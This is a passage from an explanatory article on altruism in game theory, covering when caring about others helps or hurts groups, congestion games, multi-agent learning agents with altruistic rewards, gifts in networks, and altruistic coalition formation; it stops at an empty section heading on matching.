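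The size of the penalty for each additional rule is a problem for the argument. In the simulations where preferences reliably took over, it was 100 to 200 times the penalty for being able to work out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but reply that people need to acquire the ability to reason only once, whereas they have to learn each rule and recognise when to use it. The simulations also included only two games, so they probably understate how many rules a person would need in real life. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured these penalties.

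Complexity also matters to an objection known as the secret handshake. Suppose everyone at the lake has the stable weight of −0.2 and overfishes. Newcomers could fish as much as the others when they meet them, but hold back when they recognise one another. They would do as well as the others in mixed pairs and better among themselves, so they would spread. If people can see preferences and any preference can arise, this argument implies that no outcome is stable if both players could do better, which rules out the spiteful one. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that the newcomers need a more complicated strategy to tell the two kinds of partner apart. In a single game, even a small penalty for complexity can stop newcomers from invading a population that follows the simple selfish rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture that the same holds across many games if the penalty is large enough.

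If agents must use the same weight in many games, the weight that evolves depends on the mix of games. When half the games in the simulations had an $s$ of −0.5 and half had an $s$ of 0.5, the weight that evolved was positive. When the games involved either strong competition ($s = -0.75$) or very weak teamwork ($s = 0.05$), the weight was negative even if only about a tenth of the games were competitive. A few interactions with large effects on others can therefore determine how people behave in the rest.

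New technology can also change the mix of preferences in a population. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the indirect approach to conditional cooperators, people willing to cooperate if others do, and finds that moral AI creates selection pressure against the preferences that make it valuable. The model also allows several equilibria at once. If conditional cooperators earn more in one equilibrium and less in another, payoffs alone don't determine how preferences evolve.

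## Do groups of people who care about each other do better?

A group with affinity weights doesn't automatically earn more than a selfish one, but in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, it does if the weights are high enough. Ana cooperates with a cooperator if her weight on the other player's payoff is above 2/3, and with a defector if it is above 1/4. Suppose she and her brother put the same weight $w$ on each other's payoffs.

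| Common weight | Best choice for each | Equilibrium | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect whatever the other does | Both defect | 2 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | The opposite of what the other does | One cooperates, one defects | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate whatever the other does | Both cooperate | 6 |

The siblings' total payoff rises at each threshold, but in the middle range the one who defects gets all of it. Each would rather be the defector, so they have to agree on who cooperates. In another equilibrium, both choose at random and cooperate with probability $(4w-1)/(1+w)$. At a weight of 0.5, each then earns 2.56 on average.

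### How altruism can make things worse

In other games, altruism can lower everyone's payoff. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) showed that altruism can create a coordination problem where selfish people would have none. Suppose two students are deciding whether to study for an exam. Each gets 2 if both study and 0 if neither does. If only one studies, that student gets 2 and the other gets −4. A selfish student studies regardless of what the other does, so both get 2.

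Now suppose each student cares about the other as much as about themselves, so both try to maximise the total. The total is 4 if both study, 0 if neither does and −2 if only one does. When neither is studying, a student who starts alone lowers the total, so both stay idle for the other's sake. This second equilibrium appears once the weight each gives the other's payoff reaches 0.5, because a student who starts alone gains 2 while the other loses 4. Both studying is still an equilibrium, and two friends who can talk should have little trouble choosing it.

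Corts also showed that people who care about others, but less than they care about themselves, can end up with a lower total payoff than selfish people even without a coordination problem. Suppose Ana and her brother share a house. She decides whether to clean up after him, and he decides whether to throw a party. The table gives Ana's payoff first.

| | Brother stays quiet | Brother throws a party |
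|---|---|---|
| **Ana doesn't clean** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| **Ana cleans** | −1, 3 | −8, 7 |

If both are selfish, Ana never cleans, so her brother doesn't think a party is worth the mess, and the total is 0. If both have a weight of 0.5, Ana cleans whatever he does. A party then raises his payoff by 4 and lowers hers by 7, which he counts as 3.5, so he throws it and the total is −1. If both have a weight of 1, she cleans, he stays quiet and the total is 2. For any weight between 1/3 and 4/7, he throws the party in the only equilibrium. Ana's help removes the mess that would have deterred him, much as the parent's gift in the Samaritan's dilemma removes the child's reason to work.

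Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out in 1988 that altruism can also make threats less believable. Suppose that each week Ana can do her brother a favour that lowers her welfare by 2 and raises his by 10. He can do her one that lowers his welfare by 2 and raises hers by 3. If they are selfish but patient, they can keep exchanging favours because each would stop if the other did. Ana then gains 1 a week and he gains 8. If they put a weight of 0.3 on each other's welfare, Ana would rather help him even if he never returns the favour, since $-2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 1$. He no longer believes that she would stop for good, and he doesn't care enough about her to return the favour without that threat. She loses 2 a week, he gains 10, and their total gain falls from 9 to 8. She could still threaten to stop for a few weeks, but only if carrying out the threat would benefit her later.

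### Stable and unstable equilibria

Milchtaich found that whether altruism helps or hurts a group depends on the stability of the equilibrium. In symmetric games where everyone puts the same weight on others' payoffs and that weight rises gradually, payoffs rise or stay the same if the equilibrium is stable throughout. Payoffs fall if it is definitely unstable, meaning that incentives push people further away after any small departure.

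To test whether a strategy $y$ is stable in a two-player game, compare it with a nearby strategy $x$. Let $g(x,y)$ be the corrected utility of someone who chooses $x$ when the other player chooses $y$. Then $y$ is stable if, for every nearby $x$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(y,y) + g(x,x) - g(y,x)\,\big] < 0$$

The first two terms are the gain from being the first to switch from $y$ to $x$, and the last two are the gain from switching after the other player has. If the average of these two gains is positive for every nearby $x$, $y$ is definitely unstable.

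Milchtaich's main example has two firms that sell the same good, which costs nothing to make. When their total output is $Q$, the price is

$$P(Q) = \big[(Q+0.4)\,\ln(Q+1.4)\big]^{-3/2}$$

Each firm maximises its own profit plus $w$ times its rival's. The game has two equilibria when $w$ is near zero. Solving for them at two weights gives these values for each firm:

| Equilibrium | Output at $w = 0$ | Output at $w = 0.05$ | Profit at $w = 0$ | Profit at $w = 0.05$ |
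|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Unstable | 3.9 | 13.4 | 0.050 | 0.015 |

A firm's output lowers the price its rival gets, so a firm that cares about its rival produces less for any given level of the rival's output. At the stable equilibrium, a firm responds to an extra unit from its rival by producing less than one extra unit. When both firms become more altruistic, output falls and the price rises. At the unstable equilibrium, each firm responds to an extra unit from its rival by producing more than one extra unit. Altruism makes both firms want to produce less, and only higher output by the rival can offset this, so equilibrium output rises.

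In this example, the fall in profit at the unstable equilibrium is less worrying than it looks because that equilibrium is a tipping point. Firms that start between the two equilibria and keep responding to each other end up at the stable one. Raising the weight to 0.05 moves the tipping point from 3.9 to 13.4, so the firms can start with much higher outputs and still reach the profitable equilibrium.

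Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma have a tipping point too. One such version lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4 and raises the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2. For weights between 1/3 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. In a third, unstable equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability $2(1-w)/(1+w)$. As the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, this probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the average payoff falls from 2.44 to 2.25. But in a large population that meets in pairs, the same rise in weight lowers the share of people who must cooperate before cooperating gives more corrected utility than defecting, from two thirds to half.

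Some unstable equilibria are not tipping points between better and worse outcomes. In one of Milchtaich's variants of rock–paper–scissors, the only equilibrium is definitely unstable, and the average payoff falls from −0.41 for selfish players to −0.44 for players with a weight of 0.4. He also shows that payoffs can fall at an equilibrium that fails his stability test but is stable under replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. People would therefore not always quickly leave an equilibrium that is unstable in his sense.

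The result follows one equilibrium as the weight gradually rises, so it doesn't rule out a jump to a worse one, as when the altruistic students stop studying. Milchtaich rules out such jumps in symmetric two-player games where a player always gains less from switching strategies if the other player has made the same switch. For example, when two firms compete, making both more altruistic never lowers their profits, however large the change, if each additional unit of total output adds less to their combined revenue than the one before.

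### When people affect one another only through their feelings

Ray and Vohra proved a more general result. If people affect one another only through their utilities, and those utilities form a coherent system, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether the people love or hate one another. The theorem is about corrected utility, which Ray and Vohra call "payoff", not money or consumption.

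The linear model for two people shows why the result holds. Let Ana's private utility be $f$, which depends only on her own action, and her brother's be $g$, which depends only on his:

$$u_1 = f + a\,u_2, \qquad u_2 = g + b\,u_1$$

Ana and her brother can't change each other's private utility, so when $ab$ is below 1, each does best by maximising their own. Any other pair of actions lowers her private utility $f$ by $F \ge 0$ and his private utility $g$ by $G \ge 0$. Her utility then changes by $-(F + aG)/(1-ab)$ and his by $-(G + bF)/(1-ab)$. If both weights are positive, neither can gain. If both are negative, Ana gains only if $|a|G$ is greater than $F$, and her brother gains only if $|b|F$ is greater than $G$. They can't both gain, because that would require $ab$ to be above 1.

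The theorem shows that love or hate alone doesn't make an equilibrium inefficient when people have no other effect on one another. It doesn't show that affection makes groups cooperate, since the siblings in this example do exactly what two selfish people would do.

The general proof has two steps. Ray and Vohra show that in a coherent system, a new action raises Ana's utility after everyone has reacted if and only if it would do so with everyone else's utility held fixed. She can therefore choose correctly by assuming that the others' utilities will stay the same, even though her brother's will respond to hers.

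The second step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose another pair of actions would make both siblings happier than they are in equilibrium. If we hold those actions fixed and plot each sibling's utility as a function of the other's, the two curves cross at the happier outcome, where the utilities are consistent with each other. But neither sibling wanted to switch to the new action at the equilibrium utilities, so at that point on each curve, the sibling's utility is no higher than in equilibrium. If the curves are continuous and don't go off to infinity, they must cross a second time. The same actions would then lead to two different sets of utilities, which coherence rules out. For larger groups, Ray and Vohra hold some people's utilities fixed and apply the argument to the rest, so every such subgroup must be coherent too.

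They also give an example, with a story by Bergstrom, in which hatred is too strong for the theorem to apply. Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy drinking whiskey but subtract twice the other's utility from their own. If they drink $x_1$ and $x_2$, solving the equations gives

$$u_1 = \frac{2x_2 - x_1}{3}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{3}$$

Each man's own drinking now lowers his utility, so neither drinks and both have a utility of 0, though both would have 1/3 if each drank one unit. The equations have one solution, but the product of the weights is 4, so the reactions grow without limit.

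The prisoner's dilemma doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because Ana loses money when her brother defects, however she feels about him. We can still try to write her payoff as a function of her own action and his payoff. For example, when she cooperates, she gets 3 if he gets 3, and 0 if he gets 5. But mutual defection is an equilibrium, so cooperating must give her no more than 1 when he gets 1. If her function is continuous and doesn't fall toward minus infinity faster than his payoff does, there is some number no greater than 1 at which her payoff equals his. Mutual cooperation would then give both siblings either 3 or that lower number, so the system wouldn't be coherent. Ray and Vohra show that a function with a sudden jump can avoid the second solution but violates their continuity condition. They stress that they don't think Nash equilibria are always, or even usually, efficient.

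Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis extended the theorem in *Affective interdependence and welfare*. They showed that a looser condition on the weights is enough for efficiency. For two people, it requires only that $ab$ be below 1. For larger groups, it requires that feelings don't all reinforce one another. If everyone misjudges how happy the others are, at least one person's reaction must fail to confirm the mistake. They don't require every set of actions to have a solution, but they do assume that utilities change smoothly.

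Efficiency can fail again when people share a fixed resource. In one of their examples, two people have fixed shares of a single good and can't trade. Suppose Ana has 80 per cent and her brother has 20 per cent, private utility is logarithmic, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's corrected utility. Both would be happier if Ana had less and he had more, since she wants him to have at least half as much as she does. Here one person's consumption limits the other's, so they no longer affect each other only through their feelings.

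### Traffic and the worst equilibrium

Drivers also affect one another directly by slowing each other down. Suppose many drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a second road whose travel time, in hours, equals the share of drivers using it. If they are selfish, everyone takes the second road and spends an hour. If they put a weight of $w$ on the delay they cause others, the share on that road falls to $1/(1+w)$. The average trip then takes about 47 minutes at a weight of 0.5 and 45 minutes at a weight of 1, which is the lowest possible average. According to *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024), if everyone is at least partly altruistic, altruism is guaranteed to help in traffic of this kind, where each driver is a negligible part of the total.

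A mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can do worse than selfish drivers alone. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied road networks in which some drivers, such as self-driving cars, are completely altruistic and the rest are selfish. In the networks covered by his bound, the greatest possible harm occurs when half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. It is also larger on roads where delays rise more steeply with traffic. These are worst cases, so adding a few altruistic cars to an ordinary city wouldn't necessarily slow traffic.

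With only a few drivers, altruism can lead to a bad equilibrium even if they all care about each other equally. Suppose Ana lives near the north bridge and her brother near the south bridge, but each drives to work over the other's bridge. A bridge takes 1 minute for one driver and 2 minutes each for two, and the detour to the far bridge adds 1.5 minutes. Each trip therefore takes 2.5 minutes, but would take 1 minute if they swapped bridges. If Ana switches alone, she saves half a minute but delays her brother by a minute. She switches if she is selfish, and then he does too, but if each puts a weight above 0.5 on the other, neither switches.

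The price of anarchy measures how bad such equilibria can get. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, for the least favourable game of a given type. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, derived it for games in which delay rises linearly with the number of users. As *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) restates their result, when everyone has the same weight $w$ the price of anarchy is

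$$\frac{5+4w}{2+w}$$

This rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for players with a weight of 1. The bridges example approaches 3 if the detour takes just under 2 minutes and both siblings have a weight of 1.

For the best equilibrium, by contrast, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) cites a result that the total cost is at most $2/(1+w)$ times the lowest possible total. This bound falls from 2 to 1 as the weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1. In these games, altruism therefore improves the guarantee for people who can agree on the best equilibrium and worsens it for people who might get stuck in the worst.

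The effect on the worst equilibrium also depends on the game. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues) shows that the worst-case bound grows with altruism when people split the cost of the facilities they use. The bound stays at 2 in "valid utility games", even if players differ in how altruistic they are. It improves with altruism when everyone chooses a single road from the same set. A later version, *Altruism and its impact on the price of anarchy* (2014), shows that this improvement depends on the average level of altruism. Ana and her brother got stuck because the same bridge is near for one and far for the other, which can't happen when all drivers have the same options.

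### How much altruism is enough?

Apt and Schäfer measured how much concern for others a game requires. They add a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's total payoff to each player's own. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which an outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium. (Strictly, it is the limit from above.) Since the total includes the player's own payoff, a given $\alpha$ is equivalent to a weight of

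$$w = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

The selfishness level is what a player gains by abandoning the best outcome, divided by what the group loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, and the total falls from 6 to 5. The level is therefore $2/1 = 2$, which corresponds to a weight of 2/3, the threshold for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Selfishness level | Equivalent weight |
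|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Four people contribute to a pool that doubles contributions and shares them equally | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Each of eight people can pay 3 to give each of the others 10 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Two firms choose how much to produce | Infinite | 1 |

A larger group makes cooperation easier in the third game, where each additional person benefits from everyone's sacrifice, so the necessary weight falls. It makes cooperation harder in the second game, where the total return on a contribution stays the same but the contributor's own share of it shrinks. The necessary weight there rises from 1/3 with four people towards 1/2 in a very large group. Apt and Schäfer note that people in experiments also free-ride more in larger groups and less when the pool multiplies contributions by more.

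A game can have an infinite selfishness level even when moderate altruism brings the players very close to the best joint outcome, because the level is defined by the altruism needed to reach that outcome exactly. Suppose two firms face a price of $1 - Q$, where $Q$ is their total output, and production is free. When they produce the amounts that maximise their joint profit, either firm can gain by producing slightly more, and a tiny increase barely reduces the joint profit. A firm that puts any weight below 1 on the other's profit therefore still has a reason to produce more. Yet selfish firms earn 89 per cent of the highest possible joint profit, and firms with a weight of 0.5 earn 98 per cent.

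A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because people may not reach the best outcome even when it is an equilibrium. The exam game has a selfishness level of zero because selfish students already choose the best outcome, yet more altruistic students can end up not studying.

### Artificial agents that care about others' rewards

Computer scientists have given utilities of this kind to artificial agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues tried to improve cooperation among such agents by building Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion into their rewards, so that an agent lost reward for being either behind or ahead of others. The agents played games that unfold over many steps, including Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning brings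 no reward. In Harvest, the apples stop growing back if agents pick too many.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined altruism with a preference for equal rewards. With two agents and positive rewards, the utility is

$$u = \big(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

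A lower $\alpha$ makes an agent more altruistic, and a lower $\rho$ makes it more averse to inequality. The agents compare expected future rewards, so an agent that is cleaning now can consider the apples both will collect later. The table compares these agents with agents that maximise only their own reward, agents that maximise the pair's average reward, and agents based on Hughes and colleagues' method. The Cleanup results come from ten runs of a harder version, in which attempts to clean failed half the time.

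| Agents' objective | Cleanup runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step, Cleanup | Total reward per step, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| The pair's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The second row suggests that having the right objective isn't enough. Two agents that maximise their average reward have no conflict of interest, yet in every run one did nearly all the cleaning while the other picked apples. They may have got stuck in a poor equilibrium, like the altruistic students, or failed to learn a better one. A preference for equality could help by making this one-sided arrangement less attractive.

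The advantage was smaller in the normal version of Cleanup, where both agents cleaned in six runs out of ten, compared with three for inequity aversion. Wei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\rho$ separately for each game after trying several values, and the Harvest comparison used only one random starting point. With their $\alpha$ of 0.3, when rewards are equal, an agent counts the other's reward 2.3 times as much as its own, far more than people in the experiments count a stranger's money. Stronger altruism increased cleaning, but extreme altruism made both rewards and work very unequal. Stronger fairness evened out the work without increasing total cleaning.

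Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, programmed altruism into simulated robots rather than having them learn it. A robot accepts a cost $C$ to its own progress if the benefit $B$ to another robot satisfies $rB \ge C$, as in Hamilton's rule, but $r is the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of its own. If one task matters twice as much as the other, the robots' weights on each other are 2 and 1/2. Both then rank outcomes by the same weighted sum, so they agree on who should give way.

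In one simulation, two robots have to swap places but repel each other when they get close. If each pursues only its own goal, they meet head-on and stop. If their tasks are equally important, the altruism rule lets them get past each other. If one robot's task is less important, that robot backs away from its destination until there is room to pass, then takes the longer way round.

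## Which gifts and groups are stable when people favour their friends?

People who care about their friends give them money and consider them when choosing groups. Either choice can lead to further gifts or moves. A friend may pass the money on to someone the giver doesn't care about, and members of a group may leave if they would rather be elsewhere.

### Gifts along a chain

In *Altruism in Networks*, Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016; published 2017) study a game in which everyone has an income and may give money to anyone they care about. All of them decide at the same time. If private utility is the logarithm of consumption, person $i$ maximises

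$$\ln c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} \ln c_j$$

where $c_i$ is what $i$ has left after all gifts, and each weight $w_{ij}$ is below 1. The gifts form a Nash equilibrium if $c_j \ge w_{ij}c_i$ for every pair, with equality whenever $i$ gives to $j$. Like Becker's parent, someone with a weight of one half gives until the friend has half as much.

Suppose A cares about B and B cares about C, each with a weight of one half, and A holds all 70 units of income. In equilibrium, A gives 30 to B, who passes 10 on to C. A, B and C then consume 40, 20 and 10, so C gets a seventh of the money even though A puts no weight on C.

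If they start with no gifts and take turns, A gives 23.3 and B passes on 7.8. B is now poorer than A would like, so A adds 5.2, B passes on some of that, and their total gifts approach 30 from A and 10 from B. A would be happier stopping at 23.3, but each time B passes money on, A wants to give B more. Bourlès and colleagues show that taking turns like this leads to the equilibrium whenever the equilibrium is unique.

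The equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose the concern is mutual, so that B also puts a weight of one half on A, and C puts a weight of one half on B. The gifts don't change, but all three would have higher corrected utility if they consumed 36, 25 and 9. Even C would be better off, because B's gain outweighs C's loss of 1. That allocation isn't stable, though, since B, with 25, would again want to give C more.

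### Which way the money flows

Bourlès and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists and that everyone's consumption is the same in every equilibrium. The proof rests on a single function that people's separate decisions jointly maximise, although nobody intends to. With logarithmic utility, it is

$$-\sum_i c_i \ln c_i \;-\; \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{ij}}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the gift from $i$ to $j$. The first sum is larger when consumption is more equal. The second works like a transport cost, which is low between people who care a lot about each other. Because the first sum has a single peak, consumption is unique.

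Money also moves along the chain of friends whose weights have the largest product. If A put a weight of 0.2 on C, A would still give C nothing directly, because the route through B has a larger product, 0.25. With a weight of 0.3, A would give to C directly and B would give nothing. Except for coincidences in the weights, the gifts are unique too and never form a loop.

Go-betweens like B are necessary only if people don't care enough about their friends' friends. If A's concern for B were utility-based, A would put a weight of 0.25 on C's private utility and could give C the 10 directly, and everyone's final consumption would be the same. Bourlès and colleagues prove that when concern is purely utility-based, an equilibrium without go-betweens always exists.

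CNRS Le Journal's *L'altruisme peut-il réduire les risques ?* reports that 68 per cent of families in a study of 56 Gambian villages both gave and received. Some may pass money on, as B does, but others may give in a good season and receive in a bad one, or repay a favour.

### When incomes or feelings change

The income neutrality of Becker's family extends to everyone connected by gifts, as long as the redistribution is too small to alter who gives to whom. If A earned 60 and B earned 10, for example, A, B and C would still consume 40, 20 and 10. A longer chain of gifts also worsens the Samaritan's dilemma, since C's consumption rises by only a seventh of each extra unit C earns. Tizié Bene's job-market paper *Who Bears Responsibility?* studies how the pattern of altruistic ties affects people's incentives to work when they share resources after a loss.

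However, gifts rarely connect everyone. Bourlès and colleagues simulated groups of 20 people with random weights between 0.25 and 0.75 and random incomes between 0 and 1,000. Gifts connected the whole group in only 6 of 1,000 runs. Even when all ties are strong, a group usually splits into several separate pools, so moving income from one pool to another changes what people consume.

A policy that makes incomes more equal can therefore make consumption less equal. In one of their examples, three people in a row have incomes of 3, 8 and 0. Each cares only about their neighbours, and gives to any neighbour who is more than 2 units poorer until the gap is 2. The middle person gives 3 to the last, so they consume 3, 5 and 3. If a government takes 3 from the middle person and gives 2 to the first and 1 to the last, incomes become 5, 5 and 1. The middle person then gives only 1 to the last, and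 consumption becomes 5, 4 and 2. The last person consumes 1 unit less than before because the government taxed the person who gives to them and passed most of the money to someone who doesn't care about them.

Stronger affection can also hurt people who neither feel nor receive it. If B's weight on C rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the original chain, C's consumption rises from 10 to 14.7, while B's falls from 20 to 18.4. A's also falls, from 40 to 36.8, even though A's own feelings haven't changed.

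### Friends as insurance

*Altruism and Risk Sharing in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2020; published 2021) studies how well gifts protect people from bad luck when incomes vary by chance. Economists call insurance efficient if no other way of sharing the group's income in good times and bad would raise one person's expected private utility without lowering another's. Gifts achieve this for every possible pattern of incomes only if a chain of weights equal to 1 leads from each person to every other. Such a network can still be sparse. For example, in a line of people who each value their neighbours as much as themselves, everyone ends up with the same consumption, although most of them are indifferent to one another.

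With lower weights, the length of the chains matters. In the version where people tolerate a gap of 2 units between themselves and a friend, two people connected by five links can differ by at most 10 units, however unequal their incomes. One friendship between two otherwise separate communities limits the gap between them, because money for a whole community can flow through that link. Bourlès and colleagues suggest that a few marriages between castes could have this effect in an Indian village.

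This ceiling makes altruism good insurance against disasters and poor insurance against small losses. If three friends with weights of one half each earn 40 and one of them drops to 25, the other two give nothing. In theories where people help in order to keep a valuable friendship, the reverse is true, because nobody will give more than the friendship is worth. Bourlès and colleagues compared the two motives by simulating a line of ten people in which the person at one end suffers a loss. Under altruism, that person bears all of a very small loss but close to a tenth of a very large one. They bear a tenth of a small loss and nearly all of a large one when others help only to keep the friendship.

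There is little evidence on whether altruism or insurance explains transfers better. Bourlès and colleagues cite an unpublished dissertation by Karner, who found that transfers in Indonesia tend to keep flowing in the same direction. That fits altruism better than an insurance contract, under which the usual recipient would sometimes have to pay.

A simulation of gifts among 111 households used a real network of lending and borrowing in an Indian village. Households in more central positions had steadier consumption. When two households became friends, their own consumption generally became steadier, but their friends' friends could end up with more or less steady consumption, because a new friend also competes for help. If six people are linked in a line and the two at the ends become friends, the two in the middle become less secure.

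### When the rich befriend the rich

All of this protection requires ties between people with different incomes, and homophily in income removes those ties. Suppose two people earn 70 each, two earn 10 each, and all weights between friends are one half. The table gives their consumption after gifts.

| Friendships | Two richer people | Two poorer people |
|---|---|---|
| Each richer person has one poorer friend | 53.3 and 53.3 | 26.7 and 26.7 |
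| Rich with rich, poor with poor | 70 and 70 | 10 and 10 |
| The same, plus one friendship between a richer and a poorer person | 70 and 51.4 | 25.7 and 12.9 |

The people in the second row care about their friends just as much as those in the first, but they give each other no money. The extra friendship in the last row mainly helps the poorer person who has it. Homophily weakens insurance in the same way if friends share an occupation, because two fishermen can't cover each other's losses when the catch fails for both.

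Other kinds of homophily can be useful. In *Altruism Networks and Economic Relations*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2022) consider people who choose business partners. Rich people prefer to work with poor friends even when a stranger would be more productive, because extra income is worth more to someone poor. This lowers total output but can raise welfare. Output doesn't fall if friends tend to have the skills the work requires.

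### Choosing a group for a friend's sake

In a hedonic game, people divide into groups, and each person ranks the groups they could belong to without caring how everyone else is arranged. Ten people can divide up in 115,975 ways, so researchers use simple rules to generate the rankings. Under the friends-and-enemies rule, friendship is always mutual, and a person prefers the group with more of their friends or, if the numbers are equal, the one with fewer "enemies", meaning anyone who isn't a friend. With $n$ people in total, this is equivalent to giving a group $n$ points for each friend and subtracting 1 for each enemy.

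Nguyen, Rothe and colleagues added altruism to this model in 2016, in three degrees:

- **Selfish first:** people go by their own points and consult their friends' points only to break a tie.
- **Equal treatment:** people count their friends' points as much as their own.
- **Altruistic treatment:** people go by their friends' points and use their own only to break a tie.

Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe (2023), in *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games*, give formulas for a later version. If $v_i$ is person $i$'s own points, the corrected utility is in effect

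$$v_i + w\sum_{j \in F_i} v_j$$

where $F_i$ is the set of $i$'s friends. The weight $w$ is 1 under equal treatment, at most $1/n^3$ under selfish first, and at least $n^3$ under altruistic treatment.

Suppose Ana's friends are Ben and Dan, and Ben's friends are Ana and Eva. There are no other friendships, so each friend in a group is worth 4 points. Ana is in a group with Ben and Eva, while Dan is alone.

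| Division | Ana's points | Ben's points | Dan's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Eva together; Dan alone | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben together; Eva and Dan alone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ana and Dan together; Ben and Eva together | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Ana puts herself first, she prefers to drop Eva and keep Ben, because her own points would rise from 3 to 4. Under equal treatment she stays with Eva, because her points and Ben's add up to 11 in the present group and would add up to only 8 if the two of them left Eva. She also stays under altruistic treatment, because leaving would cut Ben's points from 8 to 4.

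Leaving to join Dan is a harder case. In the 2016 model, Ana considers only the friends in her own group and takes an average. Under equal treatment, her present group scores 5.5 and a pair with Dan scores 4, so she stays. But Dan would gain exactly what Ben would lose, and Ana would gain a point herself. Kerkmann and colleagues therefore count all of a person's friends, wherever they are. The total is then 12 if Ana joins Dan and 11 if she stays, so she leaves. They also give an example in which, under the 2016 model, a person prefers a division that leaves her and all her friends worse off. Their objection is convincing, though a person who cares about other groups is no longer playing a hedonic game in the strict sense.

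### Do stable groups exist?

A division is Nash stable if no single person wants to move to another group or be alone. Such a division always exists, however altruistic people are. In one example, everyone who has a friend belongs to one large group, and each friendless person is alone. No one wants to leave the large group because they would lose all their friends.

Altruism makes little difference when one person moves alone. If Ana changes groups by herself, each friend she leaves loses $n$ points and each friend she joins gains $n$. Her friends' total therefore rises or falls with the number of friends in her group, which she already cares about. If she adds up all her friends' points, she makes the same move under all three degrees of altruism.

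The stricter test is core stability, which requires that no set of people would all prefer to leave and form their own group. If people put themselves first, a stable division is easy to find: two people belong to the same group whenever a chain of friends connects them. Anyone who left would insist on bringing all their friends, who would insist on bringing theirs, until the new group contained everyone in the old one, and anyone else they added would be an enemy.

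Greater altruism can break up such a group. If Ana, Ben, Dan and Eva are together, Ana and Ben have 7 points each, and Dan and Eva have 2 each. In a variant of equal treatment that Kerkmann and colleagues also study, people judge a division by whoever is worst off among themselves and their friends. If Ana and Dan leave as a pair, all four people have 4 points each. The lowest score that Ana and Dan care about rises from 2 to 4, so both want to leave, even though Ana loses 3 points. The two pairs are then stable, because Dan and Eva can never have more than 4 points each.

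### How hard are they to find?

Even when a core-stable division is guaranteed to exist, it can be hard to check whether a given division is core-stable. Kerkmann and colleagues show that this check is coNP-complete for people who put themselves first. It is easy to confirm that a particular set of people would leave, but no known method can always quickly rule out every such set.

For the other two degrees, it isn't obvious that a core-stable division exists. *Thou Shalt Love Thy Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest* (Rothe, 2021), a survey of altruism in game theory, gave only upper limits on the difficulty of finding out. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) has since settled four of the open questions. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) covers games without altruism, including those in which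 people add up the values they put on each member of their group. Deciding whether a core-stable division exists in these additive games belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than coNP-complete ones, even if any two people value each other equally.

Letting concern fade with network distance doesn't make the problem easier. Schlueter and Goldsmith (2020) studied people who also care about friends of friends, by an amount that depends on distance. Rothe reports that checking core stability is again at least as hard as any problem in coNP. It is also hard to decide whether a strictly core-stable division exists. In such a division, no group can leave in a way that makes some of its members better off and none worse off. The rule that solved the selfish-first case is not enough here.

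In Brânzei and Larson's (2011) model, people care only about themselves but prefer groups whose members are close to them in the network. In core-stable divisions, most members of a group are within a few steps of each other. Finding the division with the highest total utility is hard, but their method always finds one with at least half that total.

These results concern the worst case as the number of people grows. A computer can easily check every division of ten people into groups, so the results matter more for large populations, where nobody could be expected to calculate a stable division and people may keep regrouping for a long time.

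### Matching in pairs

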